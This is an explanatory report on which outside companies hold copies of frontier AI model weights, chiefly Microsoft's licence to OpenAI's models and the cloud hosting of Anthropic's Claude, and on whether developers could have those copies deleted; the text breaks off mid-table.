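# Who Else Holds Frontier Model Weights, and Whether the Developer Could Have Them Deleted

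## What it means to hold a copy of a model's weights

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude is stored as a very long list of numbers, called its weights. The developer, the company that trains the model, starts from more or less random values and adjusts them over weeks or months of computation until the program that uses them gives good answers. Training is expensive, but the trained model is cheap to run. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

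Whoever has the weights therefore has most of what the money bought. According to RAND, a thief would otherwise need only the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights, and chips to run the model on. An expert might infer the architecture from the weights. A company or ministry that receives weights lawfully usually gets the code with them, and the chips are not much of an obstacle. One server is enough for a model of 675 billion parameters (a parameter is, for practical purposes, one weight) if the operator rounds each weight to a single byte, according to *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, NVIDIA's reference page for a model from the French developer Mistral.

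Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Late in 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as releasing the weights of their frontier models, the most capable they had. It recorded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba as keeping theirs closed. Nobody gains by recalling one copy of published weights, since anyone can download another. A copy of a closed model's weights can be worth recalling, because the developer restricts who may have them but does not necessarily keep them only on its own computers.

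### Why one model becomes many copies

A model can answer a question only on machines that have its weights loaded. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, describes how this works. When a serving machine starts up, it moves the weights into fast memory attached to its AI chips. The weights stay there unchanged for as long as the machine is in service, because the chips read them at every step of every answer. During training, the weights change constantly and sit in a few tightly managed clusters. After training, the finished file goes to rented machines in other companies' data centres and stays there for as long as customers want the model.

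Cloud companies also spread the traffic for one model over several places. *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*, a page of Amazon's AWS documentation, gives the example of a request for one of Anthropic's smaller Claude models. The request is sent to Ohio, but AWS may process it in Ohio, Virginia or Oregon, so the weights have to be in all three.

Some arithmetic gives a sense of scale. Take a model of 1.05 trillion parameters whose developer stores each one in a single byte. That is a realistic size: Mistral (2026) lists its Mistral Large 4 at exactly that many. The file then comes to

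1.05 × 10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 1.05 terabytes = 8.4 × 10¹² bits.

A model with 1.05 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8.4 × 10¹² bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary inside a data centre, moves the weights in 8.4 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. At two bytes per weight, both the size and the time double.

RAND considers the size of frontier models a help to defenders, since moving terabytes is easier to detect than moving a password. Size does help against a thief who copies the weights across a network the developer monitors, but it helps much less against a lawful holder, who can copy them between its own machines on a network that only the holder monitors.

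Suppose a developer sells this model through three clouds, in four regions each, and each region keeps one backup. Other companies' machines then store 24 copies, 12 for serving and 12 for backup. Together they take up 25.2 terabytes, which would fit on a couple of large hard drives. This count excludes copies in the chips' own memory, which are lost when the power goes off. If each region ran 50 groups of chips, each with a full set of weights, there would be 600 of those copies. The next version of the model would add another 24 stored copies.

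Altered copies complicate the count further. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let customers fine-tune some of their models, which means training them further on the customer's own examples. This produces either a full new set of weights or a small file of changes that works only with the original. A developer that wanted to delete a model would have to decide whether customers' versions count as copies of it.

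Each extra copy is also another place the weights can leak from. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the ways attackers get around a good security system, and it counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. RAND bases that count on press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. A contract doesn't help the developer after such a leak, because the people who have the file never signed one.

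### Five things that people run together

When people say that a company "has" a model, they may mean any of five things. Custody is physical possession of the storage that holds a copy. The ability to run the model means being able to start it on available machines and query it. A readable copy is one that its holder can open and duplicate, which rules out an encrypted file whose key is held elsewhere. The legal right to use the model comes from a licence or some other contract. The power to stop its use is the practical ability to make the model unavailable to someone else, for instance by closing an account or withholding a key.

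Different parties can have custody of a model's weights, the ability to read or run them, a licence to use them, and the power to stop their use. In an invented example, Alder develops a model and licenses it to Birch, a bank that keeps its servers in a building owned by Cedar. Cedar has custody of the weights, which are stored encrypted on its disks, but has no key to decrypt them. The servers decrypt the weights only inside sealed chips, so Birch's staff can run the model but cannot read its weights. Alder does not have custody of this copy but can stop its use, because the model will not start without a key that Alder's computer sends each morning. If that computer breaks down, Birch cannot run the model even though its licence is still valid. Meanwhile, a former Alder engineer has an unencrypted copy on a drive at home and can read the weights, but has no licence to use them and no chips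 to run them on.

"Running on AWS" might describe quite different arrangements. In the common one that Jain and colleagues describe, the developer rents machines and controls the software on them, while the cloud company owns the hardware. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use models from several developers, works differently. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon's Bedrock team owns and operates one "deployment account" for each developer in every Region. After the developer delivers a model, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software into that account, which the developer cannot access. Amazon therefore has custody of the weights and also runs the model. AWS does not say in *Data protection* whether Amazon's staff could open the weights file.

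Encryption doesn't rule out readable copies either. Confidential computing, hardware that protects data while a program is using it, prevents the host's own software from reading the weights. But Jain and colleagues point out that in NVIDIA's version the weights are still unencrypted in the chip's memory, behind access controls, so an attacker who can physically probe the chip might recover them. They add that most serving today doesn't use this protection because it slows answers by roughly 10 to 20 per cent. Jain and colleagues propose an alternative or complementary remedy, which may give them a reason to stress the memory limitation, but that limitation comes from how the hardware works.

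### Retrieval, deletion, termination and certification

Termination ends a contract or licence. It changes what the holder is allowed to do but leaves the holder's copy in place. Retrieval means the developer gets a copy back from the holder. Deletion means somebody with control of the storage makes the copy unrecoverable. Certification is the holder's signed statement that the deletion took place.

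Retrieving weights from a holder achieves almost nothing, because sending a file creates a new copy and leaves the holder's copy in place. The developer already has its own weights and gains nothing by receiving them again. Contracts often oblige a party to "return or destroy" confidential material when the contract ends, but for weights, "return" can only mean "delete". Handing over the physical drive comes closest to an exception, but a holder that has served the model from that drive has loaded the weights into other machines and has probably backed them up, so it would still have to delete those copies.

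Some ways of deleting a file are more thorough than others. The usual delete command removes the file from the disk's index but leaves its contents in place until something overwrites them. The US standards agency, NIST, calls thorough deletion "sanitization". The July 2025 draft of its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, published in final form that September (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), defined this as a process that makes access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". A holder can therefore delete a copy thoroughly enough that an office worker couldn't recover it, but an intelligence service still could.

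One technique in the guideline, cryptographic erase, is particularly relevant to weights. The owner of an encrypted copy destroys the key and leaves the encrypted data in place. If the invented developer had encrypted all 24 of its outside copies with a single key and kept that key itself, it could make them all unreadable at once without visiting any data centre. This works only if nobody has duplicated the key or saved a decrypted version. In announcing the final text, NIST (2025) said that it clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device are "potentially acceptable" for this purpose.

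According to Blancco, a company that sells erasure software, a certificate of sanitization should record the device's maker, model and serial number, along with the method and technique of erasure. The new guideline also separates verification, which confirms that the erasing operation finished, from validation, which confirms that the data is gone. The certificate and both checks apply only to a particular device, so a holder that has forgotten or hidden a twenty-fifth copy can supply 24 accurate certificates and still have the model.

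### Who the holders are, and why a developer might want a copy gone

Four kinds of outsider commonly end up with a copy of closed weights.

| Kind of holder | Why it has a copy | Where the copy usually lies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | To serve the model to its own cloud customers | The host's data centres, in several regions | Amazon, with Claude on Bedrock |
| Investor with technology rights | Its agreement with the developer lets it use the technology | The investor's data centres | Microsoft, with OpenAI's models |
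| Corporate licensee | To run the model next to data that it will not send elsewhere | Servers that the licensee owns or rents | A bank like the invented Birch |
| Government | To use the model on networks that it closes to outsiders | Government machines, or a contractor's | The Pentagon, with Claude on classified networks |

The categories overlap. OpenAI wrote in October 2023 that it distributed the weights of its proprietary models to nobody outside the company except Microsoft, which was both its investor and its cloud host (quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*). Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, 2026). Sales through those three clouds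 made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A developer that relied on its hosts for that much revenue would think hard before demanding that one of them delete anything, whatever its contract allowed.

Still, a developer might want a copy deleted because a dangerous flaw can come to light after delivery. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic concedes in its filing that it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict. A developer can replace the model on its own service overnight, but a holder with a readable copy and its own chips can keep running the old one, and can do so without the developer's filters and monitoring.

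Misuse by the holder is another reason a developer may want a copy deleted, though misuse can be hard to distinguish from a dispute over terms. A licensee may use the model for something the developer forbids, or let a subsidiary that the licence doesn't cover use it. The holder may also break the contract in more ordinary ways, such as by not paying or by moving the copy to a country the agreement excludes. In many of these cases the developer would be satisfied if the holder stopped using the model. It needs deletion when it cannot stop the use on its own or no longer trusts the holder to stop.

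A regulator may also give the order. On June 12, 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employs. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the only way to comply was to disable both models for every customer. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that this was the first time Washington had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access to the copies at Amazon, and AWS said the request covered "all users in all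 regions", LBC (2026) reported.

That showed that use of the model could be stopped quickly, but it did not involve deleting the weights. The directive, as Anthropic described it, concerned access, and so did the request to AWS. On July 1 Anthropic restored Fable 5 for customers of its own platforms, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A regulator worried about the weights themselves, and not only about what customers did with them, would have had to ask for something other than a halt to access.

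How far a developer could get with any particular copy depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Where is the copy? It matters whose disks it lies on, in which country, and whether anyone outside can reach the network.
2. Who can run it, and who can read it? A holder that can only run the model depends on somebody else for the key or the software. A holder that can read it does not.
3. What ends the holder's right? It may be a date, a breach or a notice from the developer. If the licence is irrevocable, meaning that the developer cannot withdraw it, the developer may have no way to end the right at all.
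4. What does the contract require the holder to do with the copy afterwards? Without a return-or-destroy clause, termination may leave the holder with a file that it may not use and need not erase.
5. What can the developer check? On Bedrock, AWS writes, developers cannot see even the service's logs. A developer with no access to the disks has the holder's certificate and, if it bargained for one, an auditor's visit.

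## Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

In its October 2023 statement, OpenAI named only one outside company, Microsoft, as a recipient of its proprietary weights. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology date from 2019 and grew with each investment.

### The investments and the first licence

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option for a second billion. In return it got exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission and Microsoft of helping. Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, an early language model, in 2020. It agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023.

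Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" to OpenAI, and that he wanted to secure access to the results in addition to a financial return, according to GeekWire. (IP, or intellectual property, here means models, code and methods.) Microsoft got OpenAI's "know-how" as well as the licence through the three deals, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a Californian local news site. Microsoft could also place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, a number that will eventually rise to one for every ten people OpenAI employs.

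Microsoft's investment also gave it a say over OpenAI as a company. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 listed "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change of structure, that needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent, so it had a veto. This veto is separate from the licence. Nadella testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, not control of the company (Redmond Magazine, 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal).

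Microsoft's early licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a post on a forum about AI risk, quotes the wording. OpenAI also wrote that the licence applied to "pre-AGI technology", so declaring AGI would have denied Microsoft the new system but left its rights to earlier ones. If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2024, Microsoft would still have had its licence to GPT-4, although many people saw the exception as a way for OpenAI to get out of the licence.

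### The wording of October 2025

On October 28, 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement. They made it while OpenAI was turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Microsoft ended up with about 27 per cent of the corporation, a stake OpenAI (2025) valued at roughly $135 billion.

Under the agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032 and now cover models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to "research IP" end sooner, either when a panel of independent experts verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI or after 2030, whichever comes first. The companies define research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". They exclude from it model architecture, model weights, the code for running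 and fine-tuning models, and anything related to data-centre hardware and software.

Excluding the weights from Research IP lets Microsoft keep its rights to them for longer, because the licence that ends early covers only Research IP. The companies end the same sentence with "Microsoft retains these non-Research IP rights", which implies that Microsoft already had them. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, read the clause this way at the time. Microsoft did too, telling investors on its earnings call the next day that its exclusive rights would last until AGI or through 2030, and that it had extended "the model and product IP rights through 2032".

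Microsoft's rights may end sooner for models that OpenAI never releases. The companies put "models intended for internal deployment or research only" inside research IP, and they begin the list of exclusions with the words "Beyond that". The most natural reading is that research IP excludes the weights of a released model but includes a model that OpenAI keeps for its own use, along with its weights. Suppose OpenAI trained two models in 2026, released one and kept the other in-house, and the panel verified AGI in 2028. On this reading of the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's right to the in-house model would end in 2028 and its right to the released one would continue through 2032.

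This gives OpenAI some influence over the end date, because OpenAI decides what a model is for. But the companies don't say whether a model can change category. If OpenAI released a model, found a dangerous flaw and withdrew it from sale, it might argue that the model was now for internal use only. Microsoft would presumably answer that OpenAI had intended it for release. Even if OpenAI won, Microsoft would keep its rights until 2030 or the panel's verdict.

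Microsoft may now pursue AGI on its own or with others, but if it uses OpenAI's IP to do so before anyone has declared AGI, its models are subject to limits tied to the amount of computation, called "compute thresholds". OpenAI described the thresholds as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models at the time, so they probably had no immediate effect.

### The revision of April 2026

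In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that nothing had changed between them. Microsoft kept its "exclusive license and access to intellectual property" across OpenAI's models and products, according to OpenAI (2026). The word "access" suggests that Microsoft has more than permission to use that property.

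Two months later, an amended agreement of April 27 made Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products non-exclusive. The licence continues through 2032, and OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud company (OpenAI, 2026). In exchange for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to a cap that The Information reported as $38 billion.

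| Term | October 2025 announcement | April 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Licence to research IP | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | No mention |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap, whatever progress OpenAI makes |
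| Safety guardrails | On models after AGI | No mention |
| Compute thresholds | On models that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's IP before AGI | No mention |

The April announcement does not mention AGI. The licence has a fixed end date, and the payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so on the published terms a declaration of AGI would no longer end either one. It is less clear whether the research IP licence, the guardrails and the thresholds still apply. They may, because the companies called the new deal an amendment, and an amendment normally leaves in place whatever it doesn't change.

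The end of exclusivity did not affect Microsoft's own copy of the models. An exclusive licence restricts whom else OpenAI can license. Without it, other cloud companies can serve OpenAI's models too, which probably means more copies outside OpenAI's control. On Microsoft's earnings call two days later, Nadella said the company had a frontier model "royalty-free, with all the IP rights" until 2032 and "we fully plan to exploit it", according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings*.

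Press reports on Microsoft's quarterly filing of October 28, 2026 describe financial changes since then but no new licence terms. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to 25 per cent by June and 24 per cent by September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which relied on TechCrunch's reading of the filing. The often repeated 27 per cent figure is therefore a year out of date. The licence and the shares are separate items in both announcements, so the smaller stake is no reason to think the licence has shrunk.

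### What Microsoft has on its machines

Microsoft's right to use the weights doesn't prove that it has them. The best evidence that it does is OpenAI's own statement of October 2023, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate how widely it shared its most valuable files. In early 2024, The Information cited one unnamed person who said that Microsoft had access to the weights of GPT-4 and could therefore recreate much of the software OpenAI had been building. If that is right, Microsoft's copy was readable, since an encrypted file that it couldn't open would not have helped.

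Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers through Azure OpenAI, which it advertises as "running the same models as OpenAI" with Microsoft's security and content filtering. The weights must therefore be on Microsoft's machines, although that alone doesn't show whether its engineers can open the file.

Commenters on the forum post argued that Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft launched in early 2023, behaved like a version of GPT-4 that hadn't gone through OpenAI's safety training. They inferred that Microsoft had received the raw model and fine-tuned it separately. The timing fits, because OpenAI had finished the basic training in August 2022 and spent the next six months refining the model. But the commenters were relying on the chatbot's odd behaviour and the dates, and Microsoft could instead have received a copy that OpenAI had already fine-tuned.

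Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator with the power to demand internal documents, studied three partnerships (Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic and Google with Anthropic). Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that "multiple partnerships" gave the cloud companies access to some of the developers' core technologies, a category in which it includes models, training methods and source code. It also mentions "explicit model sharing agreements".

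The FTC staff removed names to protect trade secrets, and they don't say in these passages that Microsoft holds OpenAI's weights. "Multiple" means at least two of the three partnerships, so at least one of them must involve Anthropic. The Information had reported that neither Google nor Amazon got access to Anthropic's weights. If that report was right, the access the staff describe was something less than weights in at least one case. The findings are consistent with Microsoft having the weights, but they don't prove it.

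Microsoft would keep some of what it gained from OpenAI even if it deleted every file. In the FTC staff's study, one company described embedded employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology. At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Deleting the partner's weights would not remove those models or what the employees had learned.

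In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation", and that Microsoft also had the people, the computing power and the data. Asked in court about a similar boast, that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", he said he had been trying to keep customers calm, according to The American Bazaar. He therefore had a motive to overstate, and he was talking mainly about rights. On the weekend after Altman's dismissal, Microsoft drew up papers for a new subsidiary to take in OpenAI's staff, at a cost it put at roughly $25 billion. Microsoft might have been able to go on serving GPT-4 without those people, but it evidently thought it needed them to build later models.

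It is harder to establish how much Microsoft gets of newer models. Windows Central's *Microsoft reportedly lacks the know-how to fully leverage OpenAI's tech* cites an unnamed source who said that OpenAI doesn't have to share products still in development. The announcements of 2025 and 2026 don't specify the form in which OpenAI delivers a model, or whether Microsoft can open the file. GPT-4 is the only model whose weights Microsoft has specifically been reported to have access to.

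### 2032, breach and insolvency

None of the three joint announcements, of October 2025, February 2026 and April 2026, covers returning or deleting anything, breach, or insolvency. The contracts may well do so, since companies usually put such terms in writing when this much money is involved. The public parts of Musk's lawsuit have revealed a good deal about investment, approval rights and embedded staff, but the press accounts of it quote no clause on what Microsoft must do with the weights when its rights end.

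The 2032 date can be read in two ways. Microsoft may lose the right to use any OpenAI model at the end of that year, or the date may only determine which models the licence covers, so that Microsoft could keep using whatever OpenAI had delivered by then. The April wording, under which Microsoft has "a license to OpenAI IP for models and products through 2032", fits the first reading better. On that reading, Microsoft would start 2033 with model files it had no permission to run. Most would be obsolete, but those from 2031 and 2032 could be among the most capable in the world. Whether Microsoft had to erase them would depend on contract terms that the announcements leave out.

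Microsoft could breach the contract sooner, for example by using OpenAI's technology to train a system above the compute thresholds. A serious breach often entitles the other side to end a contract, but well-advised companies tend to negotiate this in advance, and Microsoft, having invested $13 billion, would have had good reason to ask for a licence that survived a dispute. If the contract limits OpenAI to compensation, Microsoft could exceed the thresholds, pay, and keep both the weights and the right to use them. The announcements don't reveal whether OpenAI could end the licence after a breach.

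OpenAI's insolvency would probably strengthen Microsoft's hold on the weights. US bankruptcy law lets many licensees keep using licensed intellectual property after the licensor fails, and Microsoft would also be a large creditor. OpenAI owed it $7.2 billion at the end of September 2026, according to Infobae. A buyer of OpenAI's assets might want Microsoft's copy deleted, since a model is worth more if nobody else has it. But the buyer would inherit any licence OpenAI had granted, and it would need Microsoft's cooperation while the estate owed Microsoft billions.

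### What the safety guardrails could require

The phrase "appropriate safety guardrails" is the closest the published terms come to a safety condition on Microsoft's use of the models, and it applies to models developed after AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft did not announce who decides what is appropriate or what happens if Microsoft falls short. If the April amendment removed the expert panel, it is unclear how anyone would know when the condition had begun to apply.

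The phrase could cover several obligations. Microsoft might have to filter dangerous requests, test a model before putting it into a product, or store the weights more securely than its other files. It might need approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of the two companies whose workings the forum post calls opaque. A strict version could require Microsoft to keep the weights encrypted and let OpenAI hold a key, which would give OpenAI the power to stop the model, but neither company has announced such an arrangement.

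Reading a duty to delete into these words is a stretch, because guardrails govern how somebody uses a model they already have. OpenAI's best argument would be that Microsoft has rights to these models only "with" guardrails, and therefore no right to run a model without them. If a judge or arbitrator agreed, Microsoft would have to stop running the model until the guardrails were in place. It could keep the weights in the meantime, and would need them to resume.

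### Could OpenAI withdraw a model?

Whether OpenAI could withdraw a model from Microsoft depends on the copy. OpenAI runs ChatGPT partly on machines it rents from Microsoft, and it can stop the model on those machines with its own software. Microsoft runs Azure OpenAI and its own assistant, Copilot, so OpenAI would need Microsoft to withdraw the copies behind those services. OpenAI's position is strongest before delivery, when Microsoft has no file to keep, but withholding a finished model that the licence covers could put OpenAI in breach.

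Microsoft might well agree to stop using a model if it had a dangerous flaw. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI and sells the models under its own name, so an accident would hurt it as both an investor and a seller. The licence also covers later models, so OpenAI could offer a safer replacement, and Microsoft's customers would hardly notice the change. If the government ordered it to stop, Microsoft would probably cut off access, as AWS did for Anthropic in June 2026. In each case, Microsoft could stop serving the model but keep the weights.

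Microsoft would be much less cooperative in a commercial dispute. It competes with OpenAI, it has said it intends to exploit the licence fully, and nothing in the published terms lets OpenAI cancel the licence at will. If OpenAI announced that Microsoft could no longer use a model, Microsoft could cite the licence's 2032 end date and keep using the model.

OpenAI also has a lot to lose from starting that dispute. In October 2025 it committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In the quarter to September 2026 it accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue, about 11 per cent of the total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). This spending suggests that much of OpenAI's work still runs on Microsoft's machines. Since April OpenAI has been free to sell its products through other clouds, which weakens Microsoft's hold somewhat, but moving is slow.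 OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and FTC staff note that changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later.

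## Claude on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Microsoft and OpenAI have published the end date of Microsoft's licence. Anthropic sells its Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and far less is public about what those companies may do with the weights. Customers can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts. The cloud company bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. Whether the cloud company has a copy of the weights it could open depends mostly on who runs the service.

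### Who runs Claude, and on whose machines

On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon runs the model in an account that Anthropic cannot enter, so Anthropic needs Amazon's help to remove anything.

In April 2026 Amazon announced that customers could also get the Claude Platform, Anthropic's own service for programmers, through AWS. Amazon lists it separately from Bedrock, which suggests that Anthropic runs it and AWS supplies the account and billing. A company could have both on one monthly bill without knowing that different firms run them.

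When Anthropic runs the service on rented machines, the cloud company can switch the machines off, but its staff would have to get around the barriers between the company and its tenants to read the weights. Anthropic can also delete the files on those machines at any time without anyone's permission.

Google probably has both kinds of copy, those Anthropic runs and those Google runs itself. The Information reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's API, through which programs send requests to Claude, runs on Google Cloud, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. A customer who buys directly from Anthropic may therefore get answers from weights in a Google building. Google also sells Claude through its own platform. If it runs that service as Amazon runs Bedrock, it operates a second set of copies, perhaps in the same building.

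When Microsoft began selling Claude through its Foundry service in November 2025, Anthropic's documentation described the models as running on Anthropic's infrastructure, with Microsoft handling access and billing. Under that arrangement, a customer could pay Microsoft for Claude without Microsoft storing the weights. This may be changing, because Anthropic has agreed to rent a great deal of Microsoft's computing capacity from November 2026.

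| Service | Who runs the model | Who stores the weights | Who could read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon | Probably Amazon's operators, unless Amazon has locked them out |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Probably Anthropic | Probably Amazon | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's API on Google Cloud | Anthropic | Google | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google's own platform | Probably Google | Google | Unknown |
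| Claude through Microsoft Foundry (as of late 2025) | Anthropic | Anthropic's hosts | Anthropic |

The last column is the least certain. For Bedrock, there is a hint in Amazon's terms for customers who have fine-tuned a model. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces a version in which Amazon promises not to "access or use your customized model" except to run the service or to comply with the law or a binding government order. Amazon would hardly need those exceptions if it couldn't access the model. But "access or use" could mean only running the model for the customer, so the clause doesn't prove that anyone at Amazon can open the file.

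### Three contracts, and the one that matters is secret

A customer who uses Claude on Bedrock makes one contract with Amazon and another with Anthropic. Anthropic's 2024 terms for Bedrock are "an agreement between Anthropic" and the customer, according to a copy kept by the security company Contrast Security (Anthropic (2024)). AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* shows the same pattern for other developers, such as AI21 Labs, which is the seller of its own models there.

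These contracts cover what the customer may do with Claude. Any duty on Amazon to delete the weights would be in a third contract, between Amazon and Anthropic, which neither company has published.

The arrangement also limits what Anthropic can find out. AWS's terms allow it to share information about a customer's use of a model, excluding the content of requests, with the model's developer. In another version of the terms that ConductAtlas tracked, a customer who consents instructs AWS to pass its content to Anthropic. Without that consent, Anthropic might learn that a customer was sending a million requests a day but not that they were about breaking into power stations, so it would have less reason to ask Amazon to cut the customer off.

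### Models that Anthropic hasn't released

Cloud companies' data centers also hold models that no customer has seen. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic treats its chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". In its April announcement, Anthropic said it used over one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude".

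An unfinished model may be worth more to a competitor than the one on sale, but Anthropic operates the rented machines that train it, so it can delete the model from them without negotiating with the cloud provider. It can't delete a copy that the provider made without Anthropic's knowledge.

Anthropic has also told investors that it is shifting from a cloud-only model toward dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report carried by CNA on a confidential draft of the prospectus. The draft put the leases connected with the chip company Broadcom at about $161.2 billion. When Anthropic moves a model to such a site, Amazon or Google no longer needs to store it for Anthropic, although the clouds' own Claude services will still need their copies.

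### What the share prospectus discloses

Anthropic filed a prospectus for a stock-market listing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2 and November 10. A company selling shares must warn investors about its main risks and attach its important contracts as exhibits, so if the terms for hosting Claude were public anywhere, they would most likely be in this filing.

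The terms for hosting Claude don't appear to be among Anthropic's 33 IPO exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes no contract under which a cloud company hosts or resells Claude. The fourteen "material contracts" cover such things as employee share plans, severance, two office leases, a chip lease and a credit agreement. The other exhibits include five financing agreements with AWS, Broadcom and Google.

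Anthropic may not have had to attach a cloud contract. SEC rules generally let a company leave out ordinary business contracts unless it depends substantially on a particular one. Anthropic sells through three clouds and could argue that it doesn't depend substantially on any one contract. That argument would be weaker for the cloud that brings in the most revenue.

The contracts that Anthropic did attach are heavily redacted. The SEC allows a company to black out immaterial details that it treats as private. Anthropic used this rule to redact the price of its chips, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity targets tied to Amazon's, among other things.

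In the main text of its prospectus, Anthropic warns that the cloud companies could favour their own models, that they can see its prices and commercial terms, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. The warnings reported in the press are about money and competition, and none of the quoted passages covers who may open the weights or what a partner must do with them when a contract ends. The FTC staff report on cloud partnerships is still the best official evidence on access.

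Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes control of the company itself much more clearly. Anthropic's "strategic business partners" mainly hold Class N shares, which carry votes only where the law requires them. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the directors. The founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Amazon has no votes, no seat on the board and no right to send an observer, according to Mint's *Explained*.

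Reports differ on Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Mint says it is capped at 12 per cent. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, a Russian article relaying TechCrunch, says Amazon will own 14.7 per cent after the listing and Google 13.7 per cent. The cap may exclude some shares or change with the listing.

None of the three cloud companies could outvote a decision by Anthropic's board to withdraw a model. Anthropic is better placed in this respect than OpenAI was in 2019, when Microsoft had a veto over OpenAI's biggest decisions. But votes in Anthropic don't affect what Amazon does with its own disks.

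### What the money does to Anthropic's bargaining power

Anthropic earned about $7.8 billion through the three clouds in the first half of 2026, which was 48 per cent of its revenue, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Many of these customers chose Claude on Bedrock because their data and accounts were already with Amazon, so if Anthropic lost them it couldn't quickly win them back.

Anthropic also buys most of its computing power from companies that sell its models, and it must pay them whether or not it uses the capacity. The table lists the largest service contracts, excluding the Broadcom leases.

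| Supplier | Amount | Runs to | How Anthropic could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | It must pay any shortfall |
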